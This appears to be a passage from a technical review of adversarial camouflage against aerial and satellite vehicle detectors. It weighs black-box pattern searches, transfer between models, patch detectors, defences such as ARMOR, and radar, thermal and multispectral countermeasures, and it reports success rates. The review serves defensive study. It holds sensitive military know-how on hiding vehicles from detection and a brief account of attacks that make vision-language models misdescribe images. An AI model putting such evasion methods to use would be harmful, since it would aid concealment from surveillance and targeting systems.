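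One possible explanation is that each model has learned its own responses to colour. The optimisation used feedback only from SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet, so how well the colours worked on CLIPSeg or YOLOv8n was partly luck. The palette tests cannot confirm this, because they used one model and only one run per palette. If this explanation is right, a designer cannot choose the best colours for an unseen detector. The cube decal's lead on CLIPSeg may also have little practical use, because many of its colours were well outside the printer's range.

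### Searching by trial and error

Differential evolution can search for a pattern using only a detector's outputs, without calculating gradients. It keeps a population of candidate designs and creates new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. It then runs the detector on the new designs and keeps those that lower the scores.

This becomes slow when a design has many adjustable values. A pattern of 50 by 50 coloured pixels has 7,500 of them. Guo and colleagues instead put four single-coloured squares on each aircraft. Each square has two values for position and three for colour, or about 20 values per aircraft. They compared this method with an earlier search method and two white-box methods on 407 aircraft in 100 overhead images.

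| Method | Access to the detector | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 7% | 3% | 11% |
| Bbox-Att (2024), differential evolution | Outputs | 43% | 43% | 50% |
| ColorFD, searching the whole aircraft | Outputs | 72% | 71% | 95% |
| ColorFD, searching only sensitive areas | Outputs | 79% | 80% | 88% |
| AP-PA, from the 2022 benchmark | Full | 70% | 59% | 89% |
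| BADEI | Full | 77% | 78% | 95% |

*Share of aircraft hidden in digital tests, from Guo and colleagues.*

Trial and error matches or beats methods with full access to the model, probably because ColorFD computes a new design for every aircraft in every image, whereas AP-PA uses one pattern for all of them. Shrestha and colleagues' decals also did far better when fitted to a single view. The table therefore does not show that access to the model is unimportant.

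The search requires many queries, meaning pictures sent to the detector. It runs for up to 100 rounds, with a population three times a base size. If the base is the number of values, as in common software for differential evolution, one aircraft requires about 6,000 queries and an image with four aircraft about 24,000. Finding the sensitive areas takes more queries. Guo and colleagues reduce these extra queries by making one map for a whole class of aircraft, but they apparently built the map from the same 306 jets they tested it on.

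They also cut squares from coloured paper and stuck them on four metal model aircraft, and YOLOv5u missed all four. The camera was fixed. They warn that changing the viewpoint, scale or camera position can weaken the effect, and that some designs needed several attempts even digitally. They tested finished designs only on the detector they had queried.

### Would an opponent supply the feedback?

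ColorFD needs the class, position and confidence score of each detection. The search depends on the scores because they indicate whether a failed design was still an improvement. A company that sells image analysis online might return all this to any customer, but an army has no reason to share its detector's output.

If an opponent's drones attack one painted decoy and ignore another, the designer might learn a little about the software behind them. But this evidence comes late, and an operator's decision, cloud cover or a shortage of munitions could also explain the difference. The designer also cannot collect thousands of such observations.

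*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes an early vehicle camouflage whose designers trained a stand-in network to imitate both a simulator and a detector, then searched for the pattern that worked best on the stand-in. The network had to learn from the detector's outputs, so the designers still needed access to the detector. Capturing a drone with its software intact would help much more, because the designer could then query the detector as often as needed, at least until the opponent changed the model.

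### Updates and several models

None of these studies computed a pattern for a detector and then tested it after a routine update to that detector. The closest evidence comes from models of different sizes in one family. Shrestha and colleagues' decal lost nearly all its effect between SegFormer-B0 and B2. Mei and colleagues' YOLOv5n background kept much more of its effect, lowering average confidence from about 0.9 to between 0.20 and 0.39 on the four larger versions of YOLOv5. Even so, an average of 0.39 does not prove that the aircraft were hidden, because the detector could still have found 8 of the 18 with a confidence of 0.88 and missed the rest.

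An update to a detector can spoil a camouflage pattern even if the update was not aimed at camouflage. It could also make the detector easier to fool, but the person relying on the paint would not know which had happened.

Running several models on each image makes vehicles harder to hide if the user checks every vehicle that at least one model finds. The pattern then has to fool all the models, so it can do no better than it does against the most resistant one. Shrestha and colleagues' printer-colour decal hid 1.7% of the vehicles that SegFormer-B2 found without a decal. If B2 is one of the models, the decal can hide at most 1.7% of those vehicles from the combined results, however badly the other models do. Using several models also produces more false alarms, since each adds its own.

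A majority vote gives less protection, because a pattern only has to fool two models out of three. The result also depends on whether the models miss the same vehicles. If each of three models independently misses 80% of vehicles, all three miss 51%, but if they share their weaknesses, that could rise to 80%. None of these studies reports how many vehicles a pattern hides from several models at once. Shrestha and colleagues have archived their results for each vehicle view, so someone could work this out without a new experiment.

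### General vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, and an analyst might use one to check what a detector has missed. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested one on overhead images of a vehicle with real adversarial paint or a printed panel. The closest is a simulated test by Shrestha and colleagues, who used CLIPSeg, a model that only marks pixels. It often missed vehicles that carried an ordinary decal.

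Digital attacks on vision-language models work on overhead images. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) made faint changes to whole pictures so that a model would describe a different scene, such as another type of land use. They computed the changes on five image encoders, the parts of these models that turn a picture into numbers, then tested the altered pictures on complete models. The pictures misled GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller commercial model, in 50% of cases in one set and 71% in another. Two models built for overhead imagery, GeoChat and TeoChat, gave the wrong description in 71% to 75% of cases.

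Using several encoders did not always help. With an older method, five encoders raised the success rate on InstructBLIP from 22% with the best single encoder to 42%. On GPT-5-mini, with the same pictures, the rate fell from 12% to 9%. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) notes that earlier black-box attacks on such models also relied on substitute models, so they depended on transfer.

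Fu and colleagues' attack is purely digital, so it would not help someone painting a truck. In related work, *AirflowAttack* (2026) deals with infrared overhead images, and *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) deals with models that drive cars.

A general model may also be unreliable simply because vehicles appear too small in its input images. Fu and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a frame from Shrestha and colleagues' simulated drone to that width would leave a 7.5-metre truck seen from 40 metres up only about 23 pixels long, and the model may miss it with or without a pattern. Cropping and enlarging parts of the frame would help, but if a detector chooses the crops, the general model will not be given a truck that the detector missed.

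## Finding the pattern and strengthening the detector

An adversarial pattern on a truck's roof can hide the truck from a vehicle detector, but the pattern itself looks unusual, so a defender can train a second model to detect it. If that model is good enough, the pattern makes the truck easier to find.

### How well a model finds patches

Van Etten tested this in two experiments in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*. For the first, Van Etten pasted ten published patches by Thys and colleagues and by Adhikari and colleagues onto 1,667 satellite image tiles, varying their size and position at random. A patch detector trained on these tiles reached an F1 of 0.999 on another 1,029 tiles. But the test used the same ten patterns as the training, so it shows only that a model can recognise patterns it has already seen.

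For the second experiment, Van Etten computed 24 new patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone images. They covered between 12% and 30% of a vehicle's area, and nearly all were translucent. On average they lowered the vehicle detector's mean F1 from 0.55 to 0.38, and the strongest lowered it to 0.25. Van Etten then trained a patch detector on ten of the patches and tested it on all 24. Its average F1 was 0.68, 24% above the vehicle detector's 0.55 on vehicles without patches, and it scored higher than 0.55 on 19 of the 24 patches.

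The patch detector also worked on most of the patterns that were not in its training set. It averaged 0.75 on the ten patches it was trained on and 0.64 on the other fourteen. It almost entirely missed two of those fourteen and averaged 0.73 on the remaining twelve. However, all 24 patches were made with the same software, images and vehicle detector, so another designer's patches might be harder to find.

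The 24% figure makes the patches look more conspicuous than they were. The vehicle detector's 0.55 is an average over four types of vehicle. For cars, by far the most common type, the detector scored 0.72, slightly higher than the patch detector's average. The patches were therefore not clearly easier to find than ordinary cars, but they were still much easier to find than the vehicles they covered, which is what matters to a defender who runs both models.

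### Two patches that escaped

The patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches, one of which was the most effective patch against the vehicle detector. Van Etten suggests that the patch detector missed them because they lacked colour, unlike the ten patches in its training set, although two of those ten have "gray" in their names.

| Patch, by its label | In the training set? | Share of vehicle's area | Opacity | Vehicle F1 | Patch F1 |
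|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Yes | 25% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grey | Yes | 20% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Grey | No | 25% | 80% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Grey | No | 25% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Small grey | No | 20% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Small grey | No | 16% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Tiny, coloured | No | 25% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Tiny grey | No | 25% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Tiny grey | No | 20% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.12 |

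*From Van Etten's study. A low vehicle F1 means that the patch hid vehicles well, and a low patch F1 means that the patch detector had trouble finding it.*

The patch detector found both grey training patches easily, as well as four grey ones it had not seen. A lack of colour therefore can't explain the two misses, unless the label "gray" describes the finished patterns poorly. Size can't explain them either, because the "tiny" patches covered as much of the vehicle as most of the others (the word may refer to the number of pixels in the pattern), and the detector easily found the coloured one.

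The two exceptions probably combined colour and structure in a way the training set lacked. Adding one of them to the training set and testing on the other would show how serious the gap is. If one example were enough, a defender could close the gap after capturing or photographing a single vehicle.

### The price of looking ordinary

Van Etten concludes that small, translucent patches make the best camouflage once the defender also looks for patches. The conclusion rests on scoring each patch by the higher of its vehicle F1 and patch F1. The paper reports that this score has a correlation of −0.83 with patch size and −0.76 with opacity. Negative correlations would mean that large, opaque patches are the hardest to find, contradicting the conclusion. These figures appear to be the correlations for the vehicle detector alone, printed in the wrong place.

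When recalculated from Van Etten's tables, the correlation with size is 0.46, or 0.81 without the two exceptions. The correlation with opacity is −0.05, or 0.44 without them. The advice to keep patches small is therefore sound, but the case for translucency is weaker. Translucency is also hard to reproduce on real vehicles, because a painter would have to blend the pattern with each vehicle's own colours, as the software does.

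Small patches also hide less. The two that covered 12% of the vehicle lowered the vehicle F1 score only to 0.49. Adhikari and colleagues' muted pattern also hid less.

Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, measured this trade-off more directly. They computed a separate patch for each of five ordinary photographs of aircraft. Some optimisation steps weakened Faster R-CNN's detections, and others moved the patch's colours closer to those of the area it covered. The finished patches lowered mean average precision to 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for patches made without the colour steps and 68.6% for plain white ones. The colour steps also reduced the patches' average colour distance from the aircraft by 34%. But that distance was still more than half that of a white patch, and nobody tested whether people would notice the patches,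 so "imperceptible" is too strong.

In shorter runs, Wise and Plested varied how often the software took a step against the detector. When it took a step at every iteration, the detector's mean average precision fell to 10.9%. When it took a step only at every fourth iteration, the colour distance was 68% smaller, but mean average precision was 67.6%, so the patch hid the aircraft barely better than a plain white panel.

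Another approach is to make the pattern look like something that belongs on the object. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rust-Style Patch*, gave their patches the texture of rust. On everyday photographs, the patches succeeded in 95.7% of cases when they covered 13.5% of the object, but in only 7.7% when they covered 6%. Patches added digitally to overhead images succeeded 78.2% of the time. Printed patches, tested on everyday objects, succeeded 70.6% of the time indoors and 65.3% outdoors. The researchers measured naturalness with a formula that compares how similar two pictures are, which does not show whether an analyst or a patch detector would mistake the patch for rust.

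Yan, Zou and colleagues argue that natural-looking patterns tend to be weaker because the software has fewer designs to choose from. In Shrestha and colleagues' work, an unrestricted 2-metre decal has 196,608 adjustable values, while one that must resemble a printable cargo marking has 1,386. Even with twice as many optimisation steps, the restricted decal succeeded against a pixel-labelling model in 22.3% of near-overhead views, compared with 55.5% for the unrestricted one. *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing* makes the adversarial background around a target resemble the real one. Fang and colleagues' image editing was much stronger, but each design had to suit only one photograph.

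*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of defences, though it used ground-level pictures of pedestrians. It tested 11 defences against 94 types of patch. Natural-looking patches were hard to detect, and one defence, SAC, barely reduced their effect. But these patches also did less damage when there was no defence. The average precision for people was 71% to 73% with two natural-looking types and 34% with patches made by Thys and colleagues' method.

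Zheng and colleagues concluded that the defences miss natural-looking patches because these are unlike the patches the defences were trained on. Researchers had usually attributed the misses to fine detail resembling that of ordinary pictures, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and garish patches. Unfamiliarity with the patches is also the most plausible explanation for Van Etten's two exceptions.

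### Running a patch detector alongside

The simplest defence is to run a patch detector on every image and mark whatever it finds, without changing the vehicle detector. This requires a second model, which adds its own false alarms. Van Etten's tests measured performance on images with patches, so they do not show how often the patch detector would flag ordinary traffic.

Real patches are likely to be rare, so most of a patch detector's alarms could be false. Suppose that one vehicle in 1,000 carries a patch, and that the detector finds 90% of patches and wrongly marks 1% of other vehicles. Among 100,000 vehicles, it would mark 90 with patches and 999 without, so only about 8% of its alarms would be right. Solar panels, tarpaulins and painted markings could raise the false-alarm rate.

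The other weakness is unfamiliar patterns. More varied training data helps some defences much more than others. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their large collection and tested them on a type of patch left out of the training set. With SAC, average precision for detecting people rose from 4% to 71%. With Adyolo, which adds patches to the classes a detector looks for, it rose only from 18% to 22%.

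A designer who can obtain the patch detector can also optimize a pattern to evade it, by adding the detector's score to the loss. Van Etten did not try this, so the F1 of 0.68 applies only to patches that were not designed to evade a patch detector.

### Locating and masking the patch

The software can paint over the suspected patch instead of raising an alarm, then run the vehicle detector on the cleaned image. Older methods find the patch by looking for unusually sharp changes in brightness or unusually dense detail. Newer ones use a trained network to outline the patch, or a generative model, trained on ordinary images, that removes whatever does not fit. Zheng and colleagues compared several of these methods.

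| Defence | Average precision for people | Worst case | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | – |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76% | 41% | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 72% | 30% | 0.83 s |
| SAC | 61% | 21% | 0.04 s |

*From Zheng and colleagues' digital tests on 11 detectors.*

Locating a patch accurately did not guarantee that the detector would find the person again. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches best overall, but NutNet stopped the most attacks with masks of average accuracy. Against one type of patch, the overlap between mask and patch was 49% for NAPGuard and 44% for NutNet, but the detector's average precision was 68% with NAPGuard and 80% with NutNet.

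One reason is that the overlap score counts all misplaced parts of a mask equally. Masking empty ground beside a truck does no harm, but masking the cab may hide the truck from the detector. PAD made this kind of error in Zheng and colleagues' physical tests, often mistaking people for patches. A defender should therefore judge a masking method by how many vehicles the detector finds after masking.

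Speed also limits the choice. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) points out that a drone's tracking and its reports to the operator depend on the detector. At 25 frames a second, the software has 0.04 seconds per frame, so on Zheng and colleagues' hardware only SAC came close to keeping up. PAD's 32 seconds might be acceptable for a few satellite images but not for live video.

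Masking need not do much harm when there is no patch. *PAD* (2024) reports that its method changed mean average precision on clean images by less than half a percentage point on three detectors. But PAD was much less useful in the aerial tests in *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026). In one example, it masked only one of two patches on car roofs, and the detector still missed the car with the masked patch. Wang and colleagues suspect that construction sites and other clutter made the smooth patches look normal. Most patterns designed for overhead imagery are smooth, so they lack the sharp changes that older masking methods rely on.

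Attackers who know the masking method can often get around it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD held up well. They attribute this to PAD's complexity, which makes it hard to calculate how each pixel of the pattern affects the result. A successful pattern could still exist, but it would be harder to compute.

Two "certified" defences offer proofs, but only for patches within stated limits on size and number. In tests with one or two patches, they reached an average precision of 68% to 71%, lower than the best unproven methods. One of them, ObjectSeeker, also needs exponentially more computation as the number of patches grows. This is a serious drawback for overhead images, which can contain dozens of vehicles.

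### Training the detector on patched images

A defender can also make the vehicle detector less sensitive to patterns. Adversarial training generates new patches against the detector throughout its training and teaches it to find the objects despite them. This takes a lot of computation and can make the detector worse at its ordinary job. Wang and colleagues cite one method that lowered a detector's mean average precision on clean images by 36%. When they tried adversarial training on a small set of aerial images, it was unstable and gave bad results in every setting.

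Their own method, ARMOR, published in August 2026, uses random patches instead of computed ones. It has three phases:

1. Ordinary training on images from the place where the detector will work, with simulated weather.
2. Training on the same images with everything outside the vehicles' boxes painted black and a patch of random colours in the middle of each vehicle. The detector can no longer rely on the background and learns to ignore whatever is on the roof.
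3. Training on a mixture of blacked-out and complete images, so that the detector does not come to treat everything that isn't black as a vehicle.

Without the third phase, the detector resisted patches almost as well, but it produced so many false boxes that its average precision on clean images fell from 1.00 to 0.64.

Wang and colleagues tested ARMOR on the side street from Du and colleagues' study, using 780 images for training and 63 for testing. They used Du's method to compute roof panels, either against the original detector or with full knowledge of the defence.

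| Panel | Original detector | Ordinary training only | Best of the other defences | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Made for the original detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Made with knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

*Average confidence for the cars in digital tests, from Wang and colleagues. The other defences include PAD, image compression and randomized smoothing, which averages results over noisy copies of the image.*

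The comparison in the last row is a harder test for ARMOR than for its rivals. ARMOR faced a panel computed against ARMOR itself, whereas PAD and the other add-on defences faced a panel made for the detector underneath them. Wang and colleagues then tried five variations of the attack on ARMOR. The strongest started from random colours instead of an existing pattern and lowered the average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. They changed only one setting at a time, so combining changes might lower confidence further.

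Confidence alone exaggerates ARMOR's advantage on this street. The detector with ordinary training gave the cars an average confidence of only 0.14 against a panel made to defeat it, but its average precision was still 0.95, compared with 0.97 for ARMOR. The cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the images, so a lower threshold would have let the detector find most of them with few false alarms. Lowering the threshold would be riskier in an unfamiliar place, where more of the background might score above it, and the user would have to know how far to lower it. ARMOR's practical benefit is that it still works at the usual threshold.

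ARMOR also did well on drone images of a car park. Against a panel made with knowledge of the defence, average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ordinary training. With printed panels on real car roofs on the side street, average confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38. The printed panels were made for the original detector, so the physical test did not include an attacker who knew about ARMOR.

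The method's main weakness appeared in a test with moving, palm-sized toy cars. Without any patch, ARMOR's confidence in the blurred cars was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a detector trained the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues suspect that a detector trained to concentrate on the vehicle is affected more when the vehicle looks different. Adding blurred vehicles to the training images might help, but the team has not tested this.

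### Checking across video frames

A parked truck does not disappear for half a second and come back, so software that tracks objects through a video can keep a vehicle's track going when the detector loses it. The software can also flag tracks with unusual gaps. Two or three detections a second may be enough to maintain a track.

This defence works because a pattern's effect changes as the camera moves. Van Etten cites earlier research that concluded adversarial patterns are not a major concern for detecting vehicles in video, because distances and angles vary. Physical tests by Zheng and colleagues support the premise. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres.

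Tracking needs little extra computing, but it fails if the pattern works in every frame, because no track ever starts. A hovering drone films the pattern from nearly the same angle throughout, so a long recording may add little. Gaps in a track are also weak evidence of camouflage when the detector is poor. Van Etten's detector was unreliable on trucks even without patches, so gaps would be normal. Trees and dust also cause gaps. None of the studies discussed here tested frame-consistency checks on patched vehicles seen from above, so it is unclear how many vehicles the checks would recover.

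### Sending odd cases to a person

A defender can also have an analyst check suspicious cases. Adhikari and colleagues were developing a system for this when they published their aircraft patterns. Software would flag suspected patches, and an operator would judge each one and decide how to respond. Those decisions would help improve the patch detector and train the vehicle detector to resist similar patterns.

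The main drawback is the time analysts spend checking alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 vehicles, someone would have to look at 1,089 alarms to find 90 patched vehicles. An opponent could make this worse by laying cheap printed patterns on empty ground or fixing them to civilian cars.

Analysts still never see a truck that both detectors miss. One remedy is to give them a random sample of images in which the software found nothing. This also lets them estimate how much the detectors miss, although rare patterns would require a large sample. If one image in 1,000 contained a hidden vehicle, an analyst would have to check about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

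## Checking with radar, infrared and repeated images

A visible-light pattern is computed for the red, green and blue values that an ordinary camera records. Other sensors measure different things, so the pattern may not appear in their images. A defender who suspects camouflage can check the same ground with radar or a thermal camera, or compare images from different days.

### Why radar hardly notices a printed panel

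Synthetic aperture radar sends microwave pulses from many points along its flight path. Software combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives much finer detail than the real antenna could alone. The brightness of each pixel shows how much of the pulse came back from that piece of ground.

The radar echo from a surface depends on its shape, material and roughness. A flat metal roof acts like a mirror and usually sends the pulse away from the radar, while three metal plates that meet at right angles send it straight back. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates a radar that works at 9.6 GHz, a wavelength of 3.1 cm. A coat of ordinary paint 0.1 mm thick is about 1/300 of that wavelength, so red and green squares on a steel roof return almost the same echo.

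An attack on radar therefore has to change the echo. Lemeire and colleagues do this with corner reflectors, sets of three plates 30 cm wide, placed on and around the vehicle. They added four simulated reflectors to real radar images of ten types of vehicle, mostly military, and optimised their positions and angles. The classifier AConvNet, normally right 99.6% of the time, then misclassified the vehicle in 69.1% of cases. Randomly placed reflectors caused errors in only 7.4%, so the arrangement matters much more than the extra bright spots. With eight optimised reflectors, the error rate rose to 82.2%.

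But this attack changes the vehicle's label without hiding the vehicle. The reflectors add bright spots, which might help a detector that looks for anything brighter than the ground. The simulation also ignores how the vehicle's body blocks some echoes and reflects others again. If the vehicle moves, someone has to realign the reflectors by hand. Lemeire and colleagues know of no physically demonstrated attack on radar recognition.

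The classifier may also have been easy to fool. All the images of one vehicle type show the same physical scene, so a model can learn to recognize the scene instead of the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes a radar classifier that relied more on the background than on the target.

### A patch that darkens ships

To hide a ship from a radar detector, an attacker can weaken its echo. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, imitate this by subtracting a computed pattern from the ship's pixels:

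x* = x − M ⊙ P.

This patch dims the pixels it covers rather than replacing them as an ordinary patch would. Its average strength is a fixed fraction of the covered area's original brightness. The researchers optimised it against YOLOv5-M, using a public image collection containing 39,729 ships, and tested it on 100 images.

| Patch | Mean average precision | Ships missed | False boxes per image |
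|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 4.0% | 0.04 |
| DPatch | 90.4% | 6.5% | 0.05 |
| Brown and colleagues' method | 64.0% | 30.4% | 0.67 |
| Attenuation patch | 37.2% | 41.3% | 1.02 |

*From Zhang, Qin and Wang's digital test. Their text gives the first precision figure as 96.7%.*

The detector still found 59% of the ships with the attenuation patch, and false boxes account for part of the fall in precision. The comparison with the other patches is uneven, because the researchers used the correct labels to put their own patch on the ship but placed the others at random. They also did not test a plain patch that dims the ship uniformly, although a fainter ship should be harder to find whatever the patch's pattern.

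Nobody has built this attack. The researchers imagine a jammer that sends a signal back to the radar along with the ship's echo, but they simulated only the effect it is meant to have on the finished image. The radar adds the two signals, so the jammer can darken a pixel only if its signal arrives out of phase with the echo and cancels part of it. That requires timing the signal to within a fraction of a wavelength.

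### Paints that match only by eye

Multispectral cameras record reflected sunlight in more bands than people can see, including near infrared. Green paint that matches leaves to the human eye may look much darker than they do in near infrared, where healthy leaves are bright.

Du, Law and colleagues (2021) used such differences for an attack in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*. They measured 80 exterior paints and calculated how each would appear in the 13 bands of the Sentinel-2 satellites. They then computed mixtures that would blend into the ground in visible light but make a detector classify the image as cloudy, so that the satellite would discard it. The detector used only three of the bands, one of them near infrared. Using all 13 seemed to protect it well, presumably because the paint then needed the right brightness in more bands at once.

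The test was digital and used 20-metre pixels, which are too coarse to show a truck. Even in a commercial satellite's 1.24-metre colour bands, a 7.5-metre-long truck covers only about 6 by 2 pixels. A multispectral check on a truck therefore mostly compares its average colour with that of its surroundings.

### Heat and emissivity

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit. The total power per square metre is

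j = ε · σ · T⁴,

where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Colour is a poor guide to emissivity. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, list two black anodised aluminiums with emissivities of 0.55 and 0.82, and a red one at 0.25 alongside red ceramic at about 0.85. Panels that look alike to an ordinary camera can therefore look different to a thermal one, and a colourful print on a single material may look almost plain.

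An attacker can fool a thermal detector with metal instead of ink. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut computed shapes from aluminium film and stuck them on a real car. The film has an emissivity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the car's surface, so it looks colder to a thermal camera. Faster R-CNN missed the car 91.5% of the time with these stickers, 6.2% with randomly shaped ones and 0.7% with none. This was a white-box attack on a detector trained on street scenes. In simulation, the stickers also hid the car from six other detectors 73% to 96% of the time, but random shapes hid it from one of them, YOLOv3, half the time. The stickers were not designed to fool an ordinary camera, and shiny metal shapes may make a car more noticeable in visible light.

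### One panel for both cameras

*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a printed panel designed to fool visible-light and infrared detection together. Some colours absorb more sunlight than others, so the panel's colour pattern also produces a heat pattern. The researchers photographed printed colour charts with both kinds of camera and trained a small network to predict each colour's infrared brightness, which let them optimise one pattern for both. In tests with YOLOv5, the panel hid 69.2% of vehicles in visible light and 73.8% in infrared. A version made without the network hid 41.3% and 20.7%.

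Long and colleagues also put 1.2-metre foam boards on car roofs and filmed them from drones, adding to Du's and Hartnett's outdoor trials with full-size vehicles. They report that the boards worked from about 10 to 100 metres away, but their main results don't break down the success rate by distance. They also tested boards in five plain colours, a control that the earlier outdoor trials lacked. The plain boards succeeded at most 5.5% of the time in visible light and 10.9% in infrared, compared with 71.5% and 75.6% for the computed pattern. However, both figures for the computed pattern also appear among the digital results, one of them at a different threshold, so they may not come from the outdoor footage.

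The heat pattern also needs sunlight. Long and colleagues calculate the surface temperature as

T = (αG / εσ + Tₐ⁴)^¼,

where G is the strength of the sunlight, Tₐ is the air temperature and α is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. At night G is zero, so every colour has the same temperature and the heat pattern disappears just when a thermal camera is most useful. The formula also ignores wind, which would weaken the pattern by day.

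To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues combine materials with different emissivities. In simulated snow, desert and city scenes, their patches succeeded 53.5% to 59.0% of the time, depending on the detector. They have not built one, and their calculation leaves out reflected heat, on the grounds that emission dominates in typical driving conditions. But a material that emits little heat reflects a lot of it. With reflection included, the difference between two materials at the same temperature is

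(ε₁ − ε₂) · σ · (T⁴ − Tₛ⁴),

where Tₛ is the temperature of whatever the surface reflects. For emissivities of 0.85 and 0.25 on a panel at 20 °C, the difference is about 111 watts per square metre under a clear sky that radiates as if it were at −20 °C. Under low cloud at 15 °C, it is only 17. The formula without reflection gives 251 in both cases, so the simulated patches probably have too much contrast, especially under cloud.

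### Combining two images in one detector

Some detectors fuse a visible and an infrared image and produce a single set of boxes. This gives the model more information but makes it vulnerable if the two images don't line up. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attack this alignment by shifting the vehicle slightly in the infrared image. On the fusion detector COMO, a camouflaged patch alone succeeded 44.2% of the time, and adding the shift raised this to 60.2%.

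Paint cannot produce that shift, which software creates by cutting the vehicle out of the infrared image, filling the hole and pasting the vehicle back slightly to one side. The researchers say the shift represents the mismatch when the two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times, but the person hiding the vehicle does not control the cameras. A defender can also avoid this weakness by running a separate detector on each image and checking anything either one finds.

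### Multiplying the success rates

Suppose a disguise evades one sensor 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, it evades both 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, so at least one sensor finds the vehicle in the other 79%. In general,

P(evades both) = P(evades the first) × P(evades the second, given that it evaded the first).

The second factor equals 30% only if the second sensor's result doesn't depend on whether the first one misses. Otherwise, the two success rates alone allow a wide range of values.

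| How the misses are related | Evades both | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 100% |
| They are independent | 21% | 79% |
| They share a cause, as in the example below | 26% | 74% |
| Every miss by the second is also a miss by the first | 30% | 70% |

For the third row, suppose that half the trucks are partly under trees, where the disguise evades the first sensor 90% of the time and the second 55%. In the open, the figures are 50% and 5%. The averages are still 70% and 30%, but the disguise evades both sensors 49.5% of the time under trees and 2.5% in the open, or 26% overall.

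Distance can cause two sensors to make the same error, since a vehicle that looks small to one camera on a drone usually looks small to the other. Fog can affect both visible and infrared cameras, but it affects radar much less. Two detectors trained on the same image collection may both be poor at finding a rare type of truck. Errors are also unlikely to be independent if the designer optimised the camouflage pattern against both sensors.

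Two sensors can also miss the same object less often than chance would suggest. For example, metal film that hides a car from a thermal camera may make it easier to find in visible light.

Long and colleagues report an overall success rate of 71.5% for YOLOv5, which is exactly the average of the visible and infrared rates. This overstates the share of vehicles hidden from both cameras, which cannot exceed the lower of the two rates, 69.2%. That share would be 51% if the errors were independent, and it could be as low as 43%. Long and colleagues could count the joint misses directly, because their drones carried both cameras.

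### Shadows, tracks and earlier images

A vehicle's shadow does not depend on its paint. With the sun 35° above the horizon, a truck 3 metres high casts a shadow 4.3 metres long on flat ground, or about 14 pixels in a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel. Radar images also have shadows, where the vehicle blocks the pulse. If the radar beam arrives at 75° from the vertical, the same truck's shadow is about 11 metres long. Trees can hide a shadow, and thick cloud removes the one cast by the sun. A detector can also miss a truck whose shadow is visible, so the defender needs a person or another model to check for shadows.

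Tyre tracks can lead an analyst to a truck parked off the road. At 30 cm per pixel, a single track may be only one pixel wide, but it can run for hundreds of metres across snow or soft ground. Tracks are much less useful on asphalt, or where many vehicles have already passed.

Software can detect a truck by comparing images from two dates, even if it can't recognise the truck. It aligns the images, subtracts one from the other and marks large differences. A truck 7.5 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers about 208 pixels in an image with 30 cm pixels, and a bright adversarial panel on its roof may make the change more obvious. But the software also marks moved shadows, ploughed fields and ordinary cars, and it misses a truck that stood in the same place on both dates. If a radar passes twice along nearly the same path, software can also compare the phase of the echoes and sometimes find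 ground that wheels have disturbed, even where the brightness has hardly changed.

Repeated images also give the detector more chances. If a pattern hid a parked truck on 70% of passes and the passes were independent, the truck would go undetected on five passes in a row only 17% of the time. But many imaging satellites cross a place at about the same local time each day. The truck may appear in similar light and from a similar angle each time, so the detector may keep missing it for the same reason.

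The activity around a vehicle can also give it away. Fuel trucks come and go, crews put up tents, and new paths lead to a group of trees. If each truck in a convoy of ten had an independent 70% chance of escaping detection, all ten would escape less than 3% of the time. An analyst who finds one truck will probably look for others nearby. None of the studies discussed here measured how often shadows, tracks or activity reveal a vehicle with adversarial camouflage, so it is plausible but untested that these signs help analysts find one.

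## Battlefield use and the consequences for remote sensing

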